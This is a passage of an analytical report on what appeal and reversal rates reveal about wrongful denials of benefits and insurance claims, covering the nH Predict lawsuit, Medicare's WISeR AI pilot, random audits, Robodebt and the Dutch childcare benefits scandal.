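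LeadingAge says that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide on admissions and the length of stays, and it treats the 97 percent reversal rate as evidence that the algorithm is usually wrong. NaviHealth's share of the requests and its higher denial rate mean that it issued about 58 percent of the denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as everyone else's, the overall reversal rate of 95 percent implies that insurers reversed about 92 percent of the other appealed denials. Reversals would then have been nearly as common where naviHealth was not involved, so the 97 percent rate does not show that its algorithm is usually wrong.

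NaviHealth's higher denial rate is better evidence that its reviews were different. UnitedHealthcare's denials of nursing facility care had also accelerated after naviHealth took over the work. But a new contractor brings its own staff and instructions as well as its software, and these figures can't separate their effects.

In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a naviHealth algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They say UnitedHealth used the algorithm's predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth has said the tool helps staff and families plan care and does not decide coverage.

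In 2025, the judge dismissed several of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with patients, which promised that clinical staff would make these decisions. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). The case was still going in late September (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*), and no court has ruled on whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials.

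The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that more than 90 percent of claim denials were reversed when patients appealed. News coverage often calls this the algorithm's error rate, but it is a reversal rate that covers only the denials patients appealed. The inspector general's 97 percent can't confirm the 90 percent figure because it concerns requests to enter a nursing facility, while much of the lawsuit is about when UnitedHealth stopped paying for people who were already there.

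The established facts are that naviHealth had such a tool, that it refused more nursing facility requests than others did, and that insurers reversed nearly all of its refusals on appeal. The lawsuit documents could show how often staff departed from the tool's prediction. If they almost never did, the denials were automated decisions, no matter who signed them.

### Medicare's AI pilot

A new Medicare pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, could give a clearer answer because the government chose technology companies to review requests for treatment approval and encouraged them to use AI. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for certain treatments in traditional Medicare that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. A human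 clinician must review every denial.

The first results include considerable information about denials but almost nothing about appeals. In a June 2026 letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress asked Medicare for the appeal rate in each state. Think Global Health recounts in *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* that when reporters asked two of the companies about their denials, both referred them to Medicare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the program's records in March and later released about 1,000 pages of them. Its account of the records includes numbers of denials but no reversal rate.

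Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which covers Washington, denied more requests than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer told Medicare before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything until it was. A patient's chances of approval in those months depended partly on which company covered her state and how far along its software was.

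The figures from Texas are more encouraging but hard to interpret. About 62 percent of requests there were approved on the first submission, and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If the software refused the other 38 percent, physicians reversed more than half of its refusals. But if it only passed on the cases it couldn't approve, as the rule on human review would suggest, the physicians had no refusals to reverse.

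The pilot's reversal rate, once available, will need to be read as carefully as the others. In Medicare Advantage, a patient can appeal a refusal before treatment, but in the pilot, a refused request can lead to a formal appeal only if the doctor provides the treatment anyway, sends Medicare a claim and has it denied, under the rules that congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Senate's record. A doctor who does that risks not being paid, so the appeals will come mostly from doctors who were confident of winning or patients who could not wait. Others can revise and resubmit the request, but an approval at that stage won't count as a successful appeal.

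Some patients may not have known there was anything to contest. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that Medicare sent to the companies between January and March. Medicare had learned that Zyter, the company for Arizona, had not sent any letters announcing its decisions. It told Virtix that providers had complained of blank or incomplete letters and that Virtix's "denial patterns" raised questions. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the medical reviews, and that it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. A low appeal rate for those months would be poor evidence that patients accepted the decisions.

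Appeals also affect how much the companies earn. Medicare pays them a share of its savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, and they lose the payment for any denial that a patient overturns on appeal. This should discourage bad denials, but only if enough people appeal. At traditional Medicare's 2022 rates, patients would appeal about 6 of every 100 denials and win fewer than 2, so a company would keep its payment for at least 98. Medicare can also reduce a company's pay if its decisions are late or inaccurate, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5 to 10 percent.

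The pilot has had a large effect on treatment that appeal statistics will not measure. Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study comparing the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in those states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than the researchers expected, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted treatments studied. The gap was widest in the first three months, when the companies had the most trouble with their systems.

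Some of those patients had a request refused or were still waiting for an answer. Others may have had doctors who decided a request was not worth the trouble, so there was no denial to appeal. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. They may not get six years of data to answer that question, because the temporary law that funds the program expires on December 11 and a House committee has voted to stop funding the program.

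## What does a reversal rate reveal about decisions nobody appealed?

In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court had to choose between very different reversal rates for the same disability program. Groups supporting Eldridge pointed out that 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The government preferred an overall rate of 3.3 percent. In a footnote, Powell added a third figure: the agency eventually reversed 12.2 percent of all denials.

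The three rates are consistent if they describe the same cases. Out of 1,000 denials, the agency reversed 122, about 89 at reconsideration and the other 33, or 3.3 percent of the 1,000, at the later hearing. If those 33 people were 58.6 percent of everyone who had a hearing, only about 56 people had one.

Powell set the early reversals aside because reconsideration took a median of two months, while people waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. Leaving them out makes sense when deciding whether the hearing should come before the payments stop, since a two-month gap does less harm. But the early reversals also corrected mistakes, so 3.3 percent can't be the error rate.

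Powell was also wrong to call the 12.2 percent an "overall rate of error," because that treats the other 878 denials as correct, including those of people who never asked for a review.

Powell gave little weight to any of these "bare statistics," mainly because claimants could add evidence at every stage. In fiscal 1973, the agency arranged new medical examinations in 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases, so the official who reversed a decision had often seen evidence that the first official had not. Powell used this point to discount the high reversal rate, but it makes the low rates just as hard to interpret.

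### From 380,000 to 3.3 million

Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of those, or 9.3 percent of all denials. Any estimate of how many denials were wrong therefore depends heavily on the 88.5 percent that nobody appealed.

Let *N* be the number of denials, *a* the appeal rate, *r* the reversal rate, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail, the number of wrongful denials is *N*[*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*]. KFF supplies everything except *u*. With 4.1 million denials, the total depends on *u* as follows:

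| Unappealed denials that were wrong (assumed) | Wrongful denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380,000 | 9.3% |
| 10% | 740,000 | 18% |
| 40% | 1.8 million | 45% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 80.7% |

The top row would be right if every patient with a good case appealed, and the bottom row if the patients who appealed had no better cases than those who didn't. The appeal statistics fit all four rows equally well.

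Both ends of the range are uncertain. If a third of the reversals happened only because a doctor sent in a missing document, and the insurer was right to refuse without it, the lowest figure drops to about 250,000. But insurers upheld about 91,000 denials on appeal, and some of those were probably wrong. The true number could exceed 3.3 million if the patients with the best cases were too sick to appeal.

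The inspector general's 2026 report on nursing facilities found that 95 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but it did not apply that rate to all denials. As quoted in AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, it concluded that "some enrollees" had been refused necessary care and that the rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed." The insurers in the report had about 86 percent of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). But nobody appealed 82 percent of the denials, and including more insurers would not have shown whether those denials were right.

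### Reversals that don't correct a mistake

A reversal rate can be misleading even about the cases that people did appeal. Let *e* be the share of appealed denials that were wrong, *s* the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong denial, and *f* the chance that he reverses a correct one. The reversal rate is then

*r* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*,

which gives *e* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). The reversal rate equals the error rate among appealed cases if the reviewer is always right, so that *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.

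An insurer may reverse a correct denial to save money. Paying for a $300 scan, for example, may be cheaper than having a staff doctor spend an hour defending the refusal. If insurers reversed 95 percent of their wrong denials on appeal and half of their correct ones, a reversal rate of 80.7 percent would mean that 68 percent of the appealed denials were wrong. If they instead reversed 70 percent of the correct ones, the same rate would mean that 43 percent were wrong.

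Whether a reversal based on new evidence reveals an error depends on what counts as an error. An approval based on Pratt's pay stubs corrects a wrongful denial, but it doesn't show that anyone misread the file. If his employer had instead cut his hours in July, after the June refusal, an approval in August wouldn't show that the refusal was wrong in any sense. Similarly, some disability claimants win before an American judge because their health got worse while they waited.

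Fresh review also adds reversals, since two careful people can disagree about a close case. The Social Security Administration's *Public Data Files* include monthly figures on each administrative law judge's decisions, which can show how much the choice of judge matters. If an office assigns cases in rotation, its judges should get similar mixes of strong and weak claims. When one judge approves 70 percent and another 40 percent, at least 30 of every 100 claimants would have gotten a different result from the other judge. One of the two judges must be wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates average at least 15 percent. The figures can't show which judge is too generous or too strict.

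The same calculation doesn't work for insurers, because nobody assigns patients to them at random. The American Hospital Association notes that some reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation in the inspector general's data ranged from 14 to 86 percent. Some of that gap may come from how insurers handle appeals, and some from which patients they refused.

### What lawsuits teach about appeals

Economists have studied a similar problem in lawsuits, most of which never reach trial. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee explain Priest and Klein's model and how well it has held up.

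In the model, every dispute is a point on a line. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the case lies, and the plaintiff should win if it lies beyond a cutoff set by law. Both sides know the cutoff, but each can only estimate where the case lies. Because a trial costs more than a settlement, they go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

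*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*.

Here *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* their combined cost of settling, and *J* the amount at stake.

Disagreements matter most near the cutoff. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on it, she puts her chances at 50 percent. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts them at 16 percent, and the two may well go to trial. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the cutoff, she puts her chances at about 2 percent and the defendant, again one standard deviation lower, at 0.1 percent, so they settle. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. As both sides get better at predicting the result, the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches 50 percent, even if they deserve to win 10 or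 90 percent of all disputes.

The idea that trials are a skewed sample has held up well, but nearly all studies find a rate other than the predicted 50 percent. Priest and Klein thought about 99 percent of American lawsuits settled, which would have made their 50 percent limit a good approximation. Later research put the figure at about two-thirds.

Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, showed that in another common model plaintiffs can win any share of trials. Whatever that share is, they might have won any other share of the cases that settled. The result carries over easily to benefits. Consider two agencies that each deny 1,000 claims, with reviewers who never make mistakes:

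| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 100 | 800 |
| Appeals against wrongful denials | 80 | 80 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 20 | 20 |
| Appeal rate | 10% | 10% |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate among denials | 10% | 80% |

Two agencies could publish identical statistics even if the people subject to Agency A's decisions are good at recognizing mistakes and those subject to Agency B's appeal more or less at random.

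Research on lawsuits suggests that we can't count on real programs resembling Agency A, even though people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for claims that did not, so the stronger claims were less likely to reach a jury. The pattern was the opposite in thirteenth-century England, where judges for a while took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries convicted 82 percent of defendants in the cases that had not settled and 37 percent in those that had. A study of New York lawsuits found hardly any difference between the cases that settled and those that didn't.

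Benefits appeals also differ from lawsuits in that the agency usually doesn't offer a settlement, so the person who lost decides alone whether to go on. In the simplest model, she appeals if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is what she thinks her chances are, *V* is what the benefit is worth to her, and *c* is the dollar value she puts on the time, money and worry of appealing. If *c* is $300, she will appeal over a $3,000 benefit when she thinks she has more than a 10 percent chance of winning. For a $500 benefit, she needs more than a 60 percent chance. Appeals over small benefits should therefore be rarer and succeed more often, even if the agency makes as many mistakes with small benefits as with large ones.

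Some of KFF's figures fit the idea that a low appeal rate means the appealed cases are strong, but others don't. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients and providers appealed 1.5 percent of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 percent of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 percent, and the lowest reversal rate, 51 percent.

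### When few appeals are a good sign

A low appeal rate with a high reversal rate might mean that a system works. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals let society use what the losing side knows about mistakes. Appeals can be cheaper than making every first decision more careful, because the higher tribunal sees only some of the cases. On this view, Medicare Advantage patients, who appeal one denial in nine and usually win, are checking the insurers' decisions for them.

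The argument depends on people knowing when a decision is wrong. Pratt can tell, because he knows what he earns. Pell may suspect that 29 hours is too few, but she can't know what the formula left out. People are least able to recognize shared errors in a secret formula, so appeals are likely to miss more of them than of ordinary clerical errors.

One way to check whether unappealed denials are sound is to compare reversal rates over time. Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's claim that nothing can be learned about the underlying cases from win rates, and suggest comparing decision-makers or periods. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024. If people had already been appealing the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have fallen. Yet insurers reversed more than 80 percent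 of appealed denials every year from 2019 to 2024.

If nothing else changed, most of the additional appeals must have succeeded, so many patients with good cases didn't appeal in 2019. This is evidence against the top row of the table, where *u* is zero, but it isn't conclusive, because insurers changed which services needed approval during those years and may have become more willing to overturn denials. We also can't infer much from it about the patients who were least likely to appeal.

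### Who appeals

People have to know they lost before they can decide whether to appeal, so unclear notices could lower the appeal rate. Federal rules require states to tell households when they deny, suspend or end benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food assistance program. In fiscal 2023, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, states sent no notice in 7 percent of the cases that reviewers checked and a late one in another 4 percent. Reviewers also found that 15 percent of notices were not specific, clear or understandable.

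Money affects the decision to appeal in two ways. As HHS OIG explains, a Medicare Advantage patient whose insurer refuses a treatment can appeal, pay for it herself or go without it. Someone with savings may pay for a scan because she doesn't want to wait. Someone without savings may put up with the pain because she has no time or energy for paperwork. Neither patient appears in the appeal statistics, although the second has lost much more.

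Illness makes appealing harder and raises the stakes, but a sick person may have help. Doctors and hospitals can appeal for their patients, and they have staff who know which documents an insurer wants. They may also lose money if the denial stands. This could be one reason patients and providers appealed 36 percent of denials for long-term hospitals, compared with 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials overall. Applicants for unemployment benefits or food assistance have no hospital to appeal for them.

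Comparing people who had help with people who didn't is a poor way to measure what the help achieved. American disability lawyers usually get paid only if the client wins, so they have reason to turn away weak cases. Their clients would win more often than other claimants even if the lawyers did nothing at the hearing.

An agency could avoid this problem with a randomized trial. Suppose it sends its usual letter to 10,000 people it has denied and a clearer letter, with a pre-filled appeal form, to another 10,000. In the first group, 1,000 people appeal and 600 win. In the second, 1,500 appeal and 850 win. The clearer letter produced 500 more appeals and 250 more wins, so about half of the people who appeal only if they get the clearer letter would win. The agency would not have to decide who deserved to win, but it would still know nothing about people who would not appeal after either letter.

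### When software writes the appeal

A language model can draft a competent appeal from a denial letter and a medical file within minutes. This lowers *c*, the cost of appealing, for someone who can't write well or is too ill to spend an evening on it. If *c* in the earlier example falls from $300 to $30, a person denied a $500 benefit will appeal when she thinks her chance of winning is above 6 percent, rather than above 60 percent.

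If software made appealing easier, more people with good cases would appeal, but so would more people with bad ones. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 patients' requests, 200 of them wrongly. Without the software, 80 of the wrongly denied patients and 20 of the others appeal, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes reverses 80 percent of the appeals. With it, 160 patients from each group appeal. The reversal rate falls to 50 percent, even though the reviewer corrects twice as many mistakes and the insurer's first decisions are no better than before. An insurer could present the lower rate as proof that its denials had improved.

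If a company selling a tool that helps people appeal denials advertised that 70 percent of its customers won their appeals, that wouldn't show the tool works, because Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7 percent of appealed denials in 2024. To measure the tool's effect, the company would have to offer it to a random half of the people who asked for it and compare how many in each half got their denials reversed. It should count everyone in each half, including those who never appealed, because the tool's main benefit may be getting people to appeal at all.

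Better writing also can't replace missing facts. A tool that prompts Pratt to report any change in his hours since March would help him more than one that cites case law.

### Checking denials at random

The direct way to learn about decisions nobody appealed is to pick some at random and examine them again. HHS OIG did this for Medicare Advantage with a sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the files, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them.

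Reviewers concluded that 13 percent of the denied requests they examined met Medicare's coverage rules. A few years earlier, from 2014 to 2016, insurers had reversed about 75 percent of the denials that people appealed. The years and the insurers don't match exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that appealed denials were much more likely to be wrong than the rest, or that insurers reversed many denials that had been correct based on the information in the file.

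Even the lower rate means many wrongful denials. Insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or less than 6 percent. If 13 percent were wrong that year too, about 195,000 denials were wrong, more than twice the number reversed.

ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that 33 denials in a small sample of 247 were wrongful. In a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. AHIP, the insurers' association, complained that the finding was misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018. That figure is correct, and it means that fewer than 1 percent of all requests were wrongly denied. But 13 percent is the relevant figure for a patient who has just been refused, because it measures how often refusals are wrong.

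It was also somewhat unclear which denials were wrong, because some insurers had applied their own medical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and Medicare's guidance did not clearly say whether they could. Starting with 2024 coverage, a later rule bars private plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare. The 13 percent rate therefore may not hold for the 4.1 million denials of 2024.

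States re-examine a sample of SNAP denials every year. The federal regulation *Scope and purpose* requires each state to draw one sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose benefits it denied, suspended or ended. Another section bars anyone who took part in the original decision, or discussed the case with those who did, from reviewing it. Reviewers normally can't come from the local office.

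Ho and colleagues' figure of nearly half for faulty food assistance denials comes from these reviews. The exact rate for fiscal 2023 was 44.5 percent, but that includes late letters and skipped steps. Reviewers found the decision itself inaccurate in 17 percent of cases, so the 44.5 percent figure is more than twice the rate of wrongful denials.

The combined rate was 43.81 percent in fiscal 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). South Dakota had the lowest rate, 7.07 percent, and Georgia the highest, 82.30 percent. Georgia may have refused many eligible households, or it may have used a form letter with a required sentence missing. The state totals don't separate these two kinds of error, so they are a poor guide to where eligible households are being refused food benefits.

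Even the 17 percent differs slightly from the rate of wrongful denials as this report uses the term. Under *Review of negative cases* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the reviewer checks whether the file supports the state's specific reason for the denial. If the state denied a family for missing an interview it never scheduled, the denial is invalid even if the family earned too much to qualify. Conversely, a reviewer who finds a wage report in Pratt's file showing $2,400 a month could mark his denial valid without learning that his hours had been cut. The rules let reviewers contact the household when the file doesn't settle the matter, but reviewers don't have to call when the file looks fine.

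States will soon have a stronger reason to watch the other sample. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), from fiscal 2028 a state whose payment error rate is too high will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, starting at 5 percent for rates between 6 and 8 percent. The error rate covers only households that receive benefits, so wrongly turning a family away doesn't raise it. A caseworker who can't tell whether a family qualifies could protect the state's budget by denying the application.

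A better review would call every household in the sample, ask what has changed and what is missing from the file, and give the case to someone who doesn't know how the first official decided. It would record wrong outcomes separately from badly written letters. It could also exclude appealed denials, which have already been reviewed.

Such a review doesn't have to be large. If Medicare re-examined 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials and found that 10 percent were wrong, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The estimate for all 3.6 million unappealed denials in 2024 would then be roughly 260,000 to 470,000 wrongful ones. The appeal statistics alone are consistent with anything from zero to 2.9 million, even if we assume that unappealed denials are no more likely to be wrong than appealed ones.

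## What can individual appeals not fix?

Even if everyone with a good case appealed and every reviewer decided correctly, some faults would remain, because an appeal concerns one person's result and ends when that result is right.

Appeals work well for mistakes about one person. The nurse may have ticked a wrong box in Pell's questionnaire, or the state may not have known that Pratt's employer had cut his hours. An official may have applied the income limit for a couple to a family of four. In each case the person knows the missing fact or can look it up, and the reviewer can correct the result without changing anything else.

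Errors that affect many people are harder to fix through individual appeals. A reviewer who restores Pell's hours leaves the formula unchanged for the other people who need lifting. If the agency deliberately wrote an unlawful rule into the software, it may accept losing Pell's case and keep the rule.

Unequal error rates don't show up in a single file. Suppose software flags 2 percent of honest claims from citizens as suspicious, and 8 percent of honest claims from foreigners. A foreigner can prove that her own claim is honest, but nothing in her file shows that the software flags honest foreigners four times as often. Even if every honest person it flags appeals and wins, honest foreigners will still go through investigations at four times the rate of honest citizens.

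People also can't appeal a decision they never hear about, such as an agency's choice to flag their file for closer inspection. And winning an appeal can't undo some harms, such as a family losing its home while it waits for a refund. Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have described most of these failures in detail.

### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and recipients with part-time or casual jobs report their earnings for each fortnight. In 2015, the Department of Human Services began using software to look for people who had reported too little, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. As *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains, the software averaged a person's pay from tax records over the fortnights in the period and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher,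 the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who did not reply, or whose explanation the department rejected, got a demand for repayment plus a 10 percent "recovery fee."

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. In each of the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned. Her annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been due no benefit, so the department would demand A$6,500 and a fee of A$650. She owes nothing, because the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, which the average does not show. Her tax record and reports are both accurate.

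Government lawyers had pointed this out in December 2014, before Robodebt began. Before the scheme, the department had used similar data only to choose files for an officer to examine, and the officer often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years before.

In many appeals, the tribunal understood the problem. According to Kyrou, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022, and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and it left two of the questions unanswered in its written reply.

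Carney told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. The department's lawyers concluded there were no grounds to appeal. But the department kept averaging other people's income and did not tell tribunal members in later cases about the ruling. According to a summary of the official inquiry's findings, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" because some tribunal members had accepted averaging.

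The tribunal's structure made this possible. First-level hearings were private, the tribunal did not publish the decisions, and one member's ruling did not bind the others. An appeal by the department would have taken the case to a second level, where the tribunal usually published its decisions. The New Daily (2023) reported Carney's testimony that, in his long experience, the department "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake. But the department took none of these losses to a second-level ruling. In May 2018, an official advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena."

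That advice made financial sense for the department. The New Daily (2023) also reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. If the debts in the 431 decisions were of average size, losing all of them cost the department less than A$1 million, while a single public ruling could cost it the whole A$750 million. An agency in that position can afford to keep losing individual appeals for years, as long as the decisions stay out of public view.

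The department behind robodebt could also prevent a ruling by giving one person what she wanted. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) describes emails about a woman who had challenged her debt in the Federal Court and had what lawyers called a "very good" chance of winning. The department recalculated her debt from her actual income instead of letting the test case proceed. She got the correct figure, which is all an individual appeal offers, but everyone else lost the chance of a ruling.

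Outside oversight also failed at first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials in the department responsible for welfare policy withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman and then gave a false account of it. The Ombudsman's report relied heavily on that department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later cited the report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people.

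The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. Its Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the process broke the law.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Many Australian tribunal members saw the fault, but the department ignored them. Appeals failed differently in the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court approved the harsh rule for years.

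The Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance toward the cost of childcare and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and keep proof. According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by constitutional lawyers at the Dutch parliament's request, officials took an "all or nothing" approach. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if she had acted in good faith.

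Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,000 and the mother €2,000. She can prove that she paid only €1,500. A proportionate rule might reduce her allowance by the unproven share of the total cost (€500 of €12,000), or about €420. Under the "all or nothing" rule, she must repay the full €10,000. Some families received about €30,000 a year, and officials could reclaim payments going back five years.

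Under the statute, a parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery," which officials read as requiring this result. The statute also lacked a workable hardship clause that would have let officials make exceptions. van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, blamed lawmakers for the unclear article and the missing clause. The Council for the Judiciary, which represents the Dutch courts, had warned when the law was in draft that a hardship clause could lead to frequent appeals. That is a weak reason to omit the clause, because frequent appeals would have shown how many families the rule was hurting.

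A machine-learning model helped choose whom to investigate by selecting applications that looked suspicious. One of its indicators was citizenship, so officials examined applicants of foreign origin more closely. A parent who received a demand for missing bank statements could contest the demand, but she had no reason to suspect that her nationality had helped get her application selected. The Dutch data protection authority established the role of nationality only in 2020, by investigating the system itself.

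Officials also acted against whole groups. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they assumed that 80 percent of the parents who used it were "bad" and 20 percent "good," and stopped payments to all of them. In the best-known investigation of this kind, they eventually found no fraud.

Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax administration appealed to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, which upheld the "all or nothing" approach. The judges may not have seen everything relevant, because officials seem to have withheld general instructions from the case files, according to the Venice Commission. On October 23, 2019, the Council of State reversed itself and held that officials had to consider whether a repayment was proportionate.

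Each failed appeal also gave officials another reason to refuse the next family. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the parliamentary inquiry's report published by the House of Representatives of the States General, lists the explanations that politicians and officials gave for not putting things right: the courts had upheld the practice, several ministries shared responsibility, and officials feared the cost and the bad publicity. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes the head of the data protection authority calling the rulings a further wrong to the parents.

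Warnings inside the administration had no more effect. In 2017 its chief legal adviser wrote a memo describing serious problems in the system, but Parliament did not see the full text until December 2020.

Between 2012 and 2019, officials also labeled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which prevented them from repaying in installments. A later review found 94 percent of the labels unjustified. That figure includes cases in which officials never recorded a reason or never told the parent what it was, so it doesn't show that 94 percent of these people had done nothing wrong. Parents could not rebut a reason they had never been given, so better appeals alone would have done little for many of them.

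### Reopening similar cases

When an agency reverses a decision, it learns something about other people's cases that they may not know. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman reported that the tax administration had handled the childcare payments of 232 families unfairly, and recommended compensation. The administration did not offer it, so parents had to apply for damages themselves. Australia eventually did better, canceling every debt that relied on income averaging and repaying what it had collected, whether or not the person had complained.

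A smaller case shows the value of reopening. Suppose a formula has shortchanged 300 people by $2,000 each. If 30 of them appeal and win, the agency pays out $60,000 and keeps $540,000 that it owes. Searching its records for the other 270 might cost $20,000. With software, this search is often simple because the agency can rerun the corrected formula on every stored case, provided it has kept the old versions and the data. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies keep both so that they can reproduce any decision someone contests, and the same records would let them find everyone else the fault affected.

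Australia replaced its tribunal in 2024, partly because of Robodebt. The new tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The president can also send a case that raises an important issue to a senior panel. Tribunal members who are not judges must then consider that panel's decision in similar cases. Kyrou thinks the old tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers.

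This is a large improvement, but two gaps remain. The powers Kyrou describes apply to warnings and later cases, and none requires an agency to go back to people it has already refused. He also acknowledges that the department could have avoided a senior panel ruling by offering to settle, much as it did with the woman's test case.

A duty to reopen could close both gaps. A reviewer who reverses a decision would say whether the reason applies to other people. If it does, the agency would have to either appeal to a body whose ruling settles the question for everyone or correct the similar cases without waiting for people to apply. It would still have to do this if it settled with one person. Until the cases were resolved, the agency would also have to stop collecting from the others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar pause for debts that a person disputes.

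One objection is that an agency might have to reopen thousands of cases because a single reviewer made a mistaken ruling. Tribunal decisions on averaging were split, with about a fifth accepting the method. The option to appeal mostly answers this objection, since an agency that thinks a ruling is wrong can say so in public and get a definitive answer.

An agency that can collect money for old mistakes should have to refund money for mistakes just as old, despite the further objection that old cases have to close eventually. Robodebt, for example, covered debts going back to 2010.

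### Suing as a group

When an agency won't reopen cases on its own, the people affected can sue together. The law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action over Robodebt, and the government settled it in 2020 for A$1.2 billion. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* calls it one of the biggest settlements the federal government has made. No recipient could have sensibly paid for such a case alone over a debt of A$2,000, and the government could not end it by recalculating one person's debt.

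Group litigation works best when one legal question decides everyone's case. Averaging was unlawful for everyone whose debt depended on it, whatever their circumstances. In Michigan's federal case, by contrast, the claimants could not sue as a class because their losses differed. A lawsuit can also challenge the cause of the harm, as the one over Missouri's call center did.

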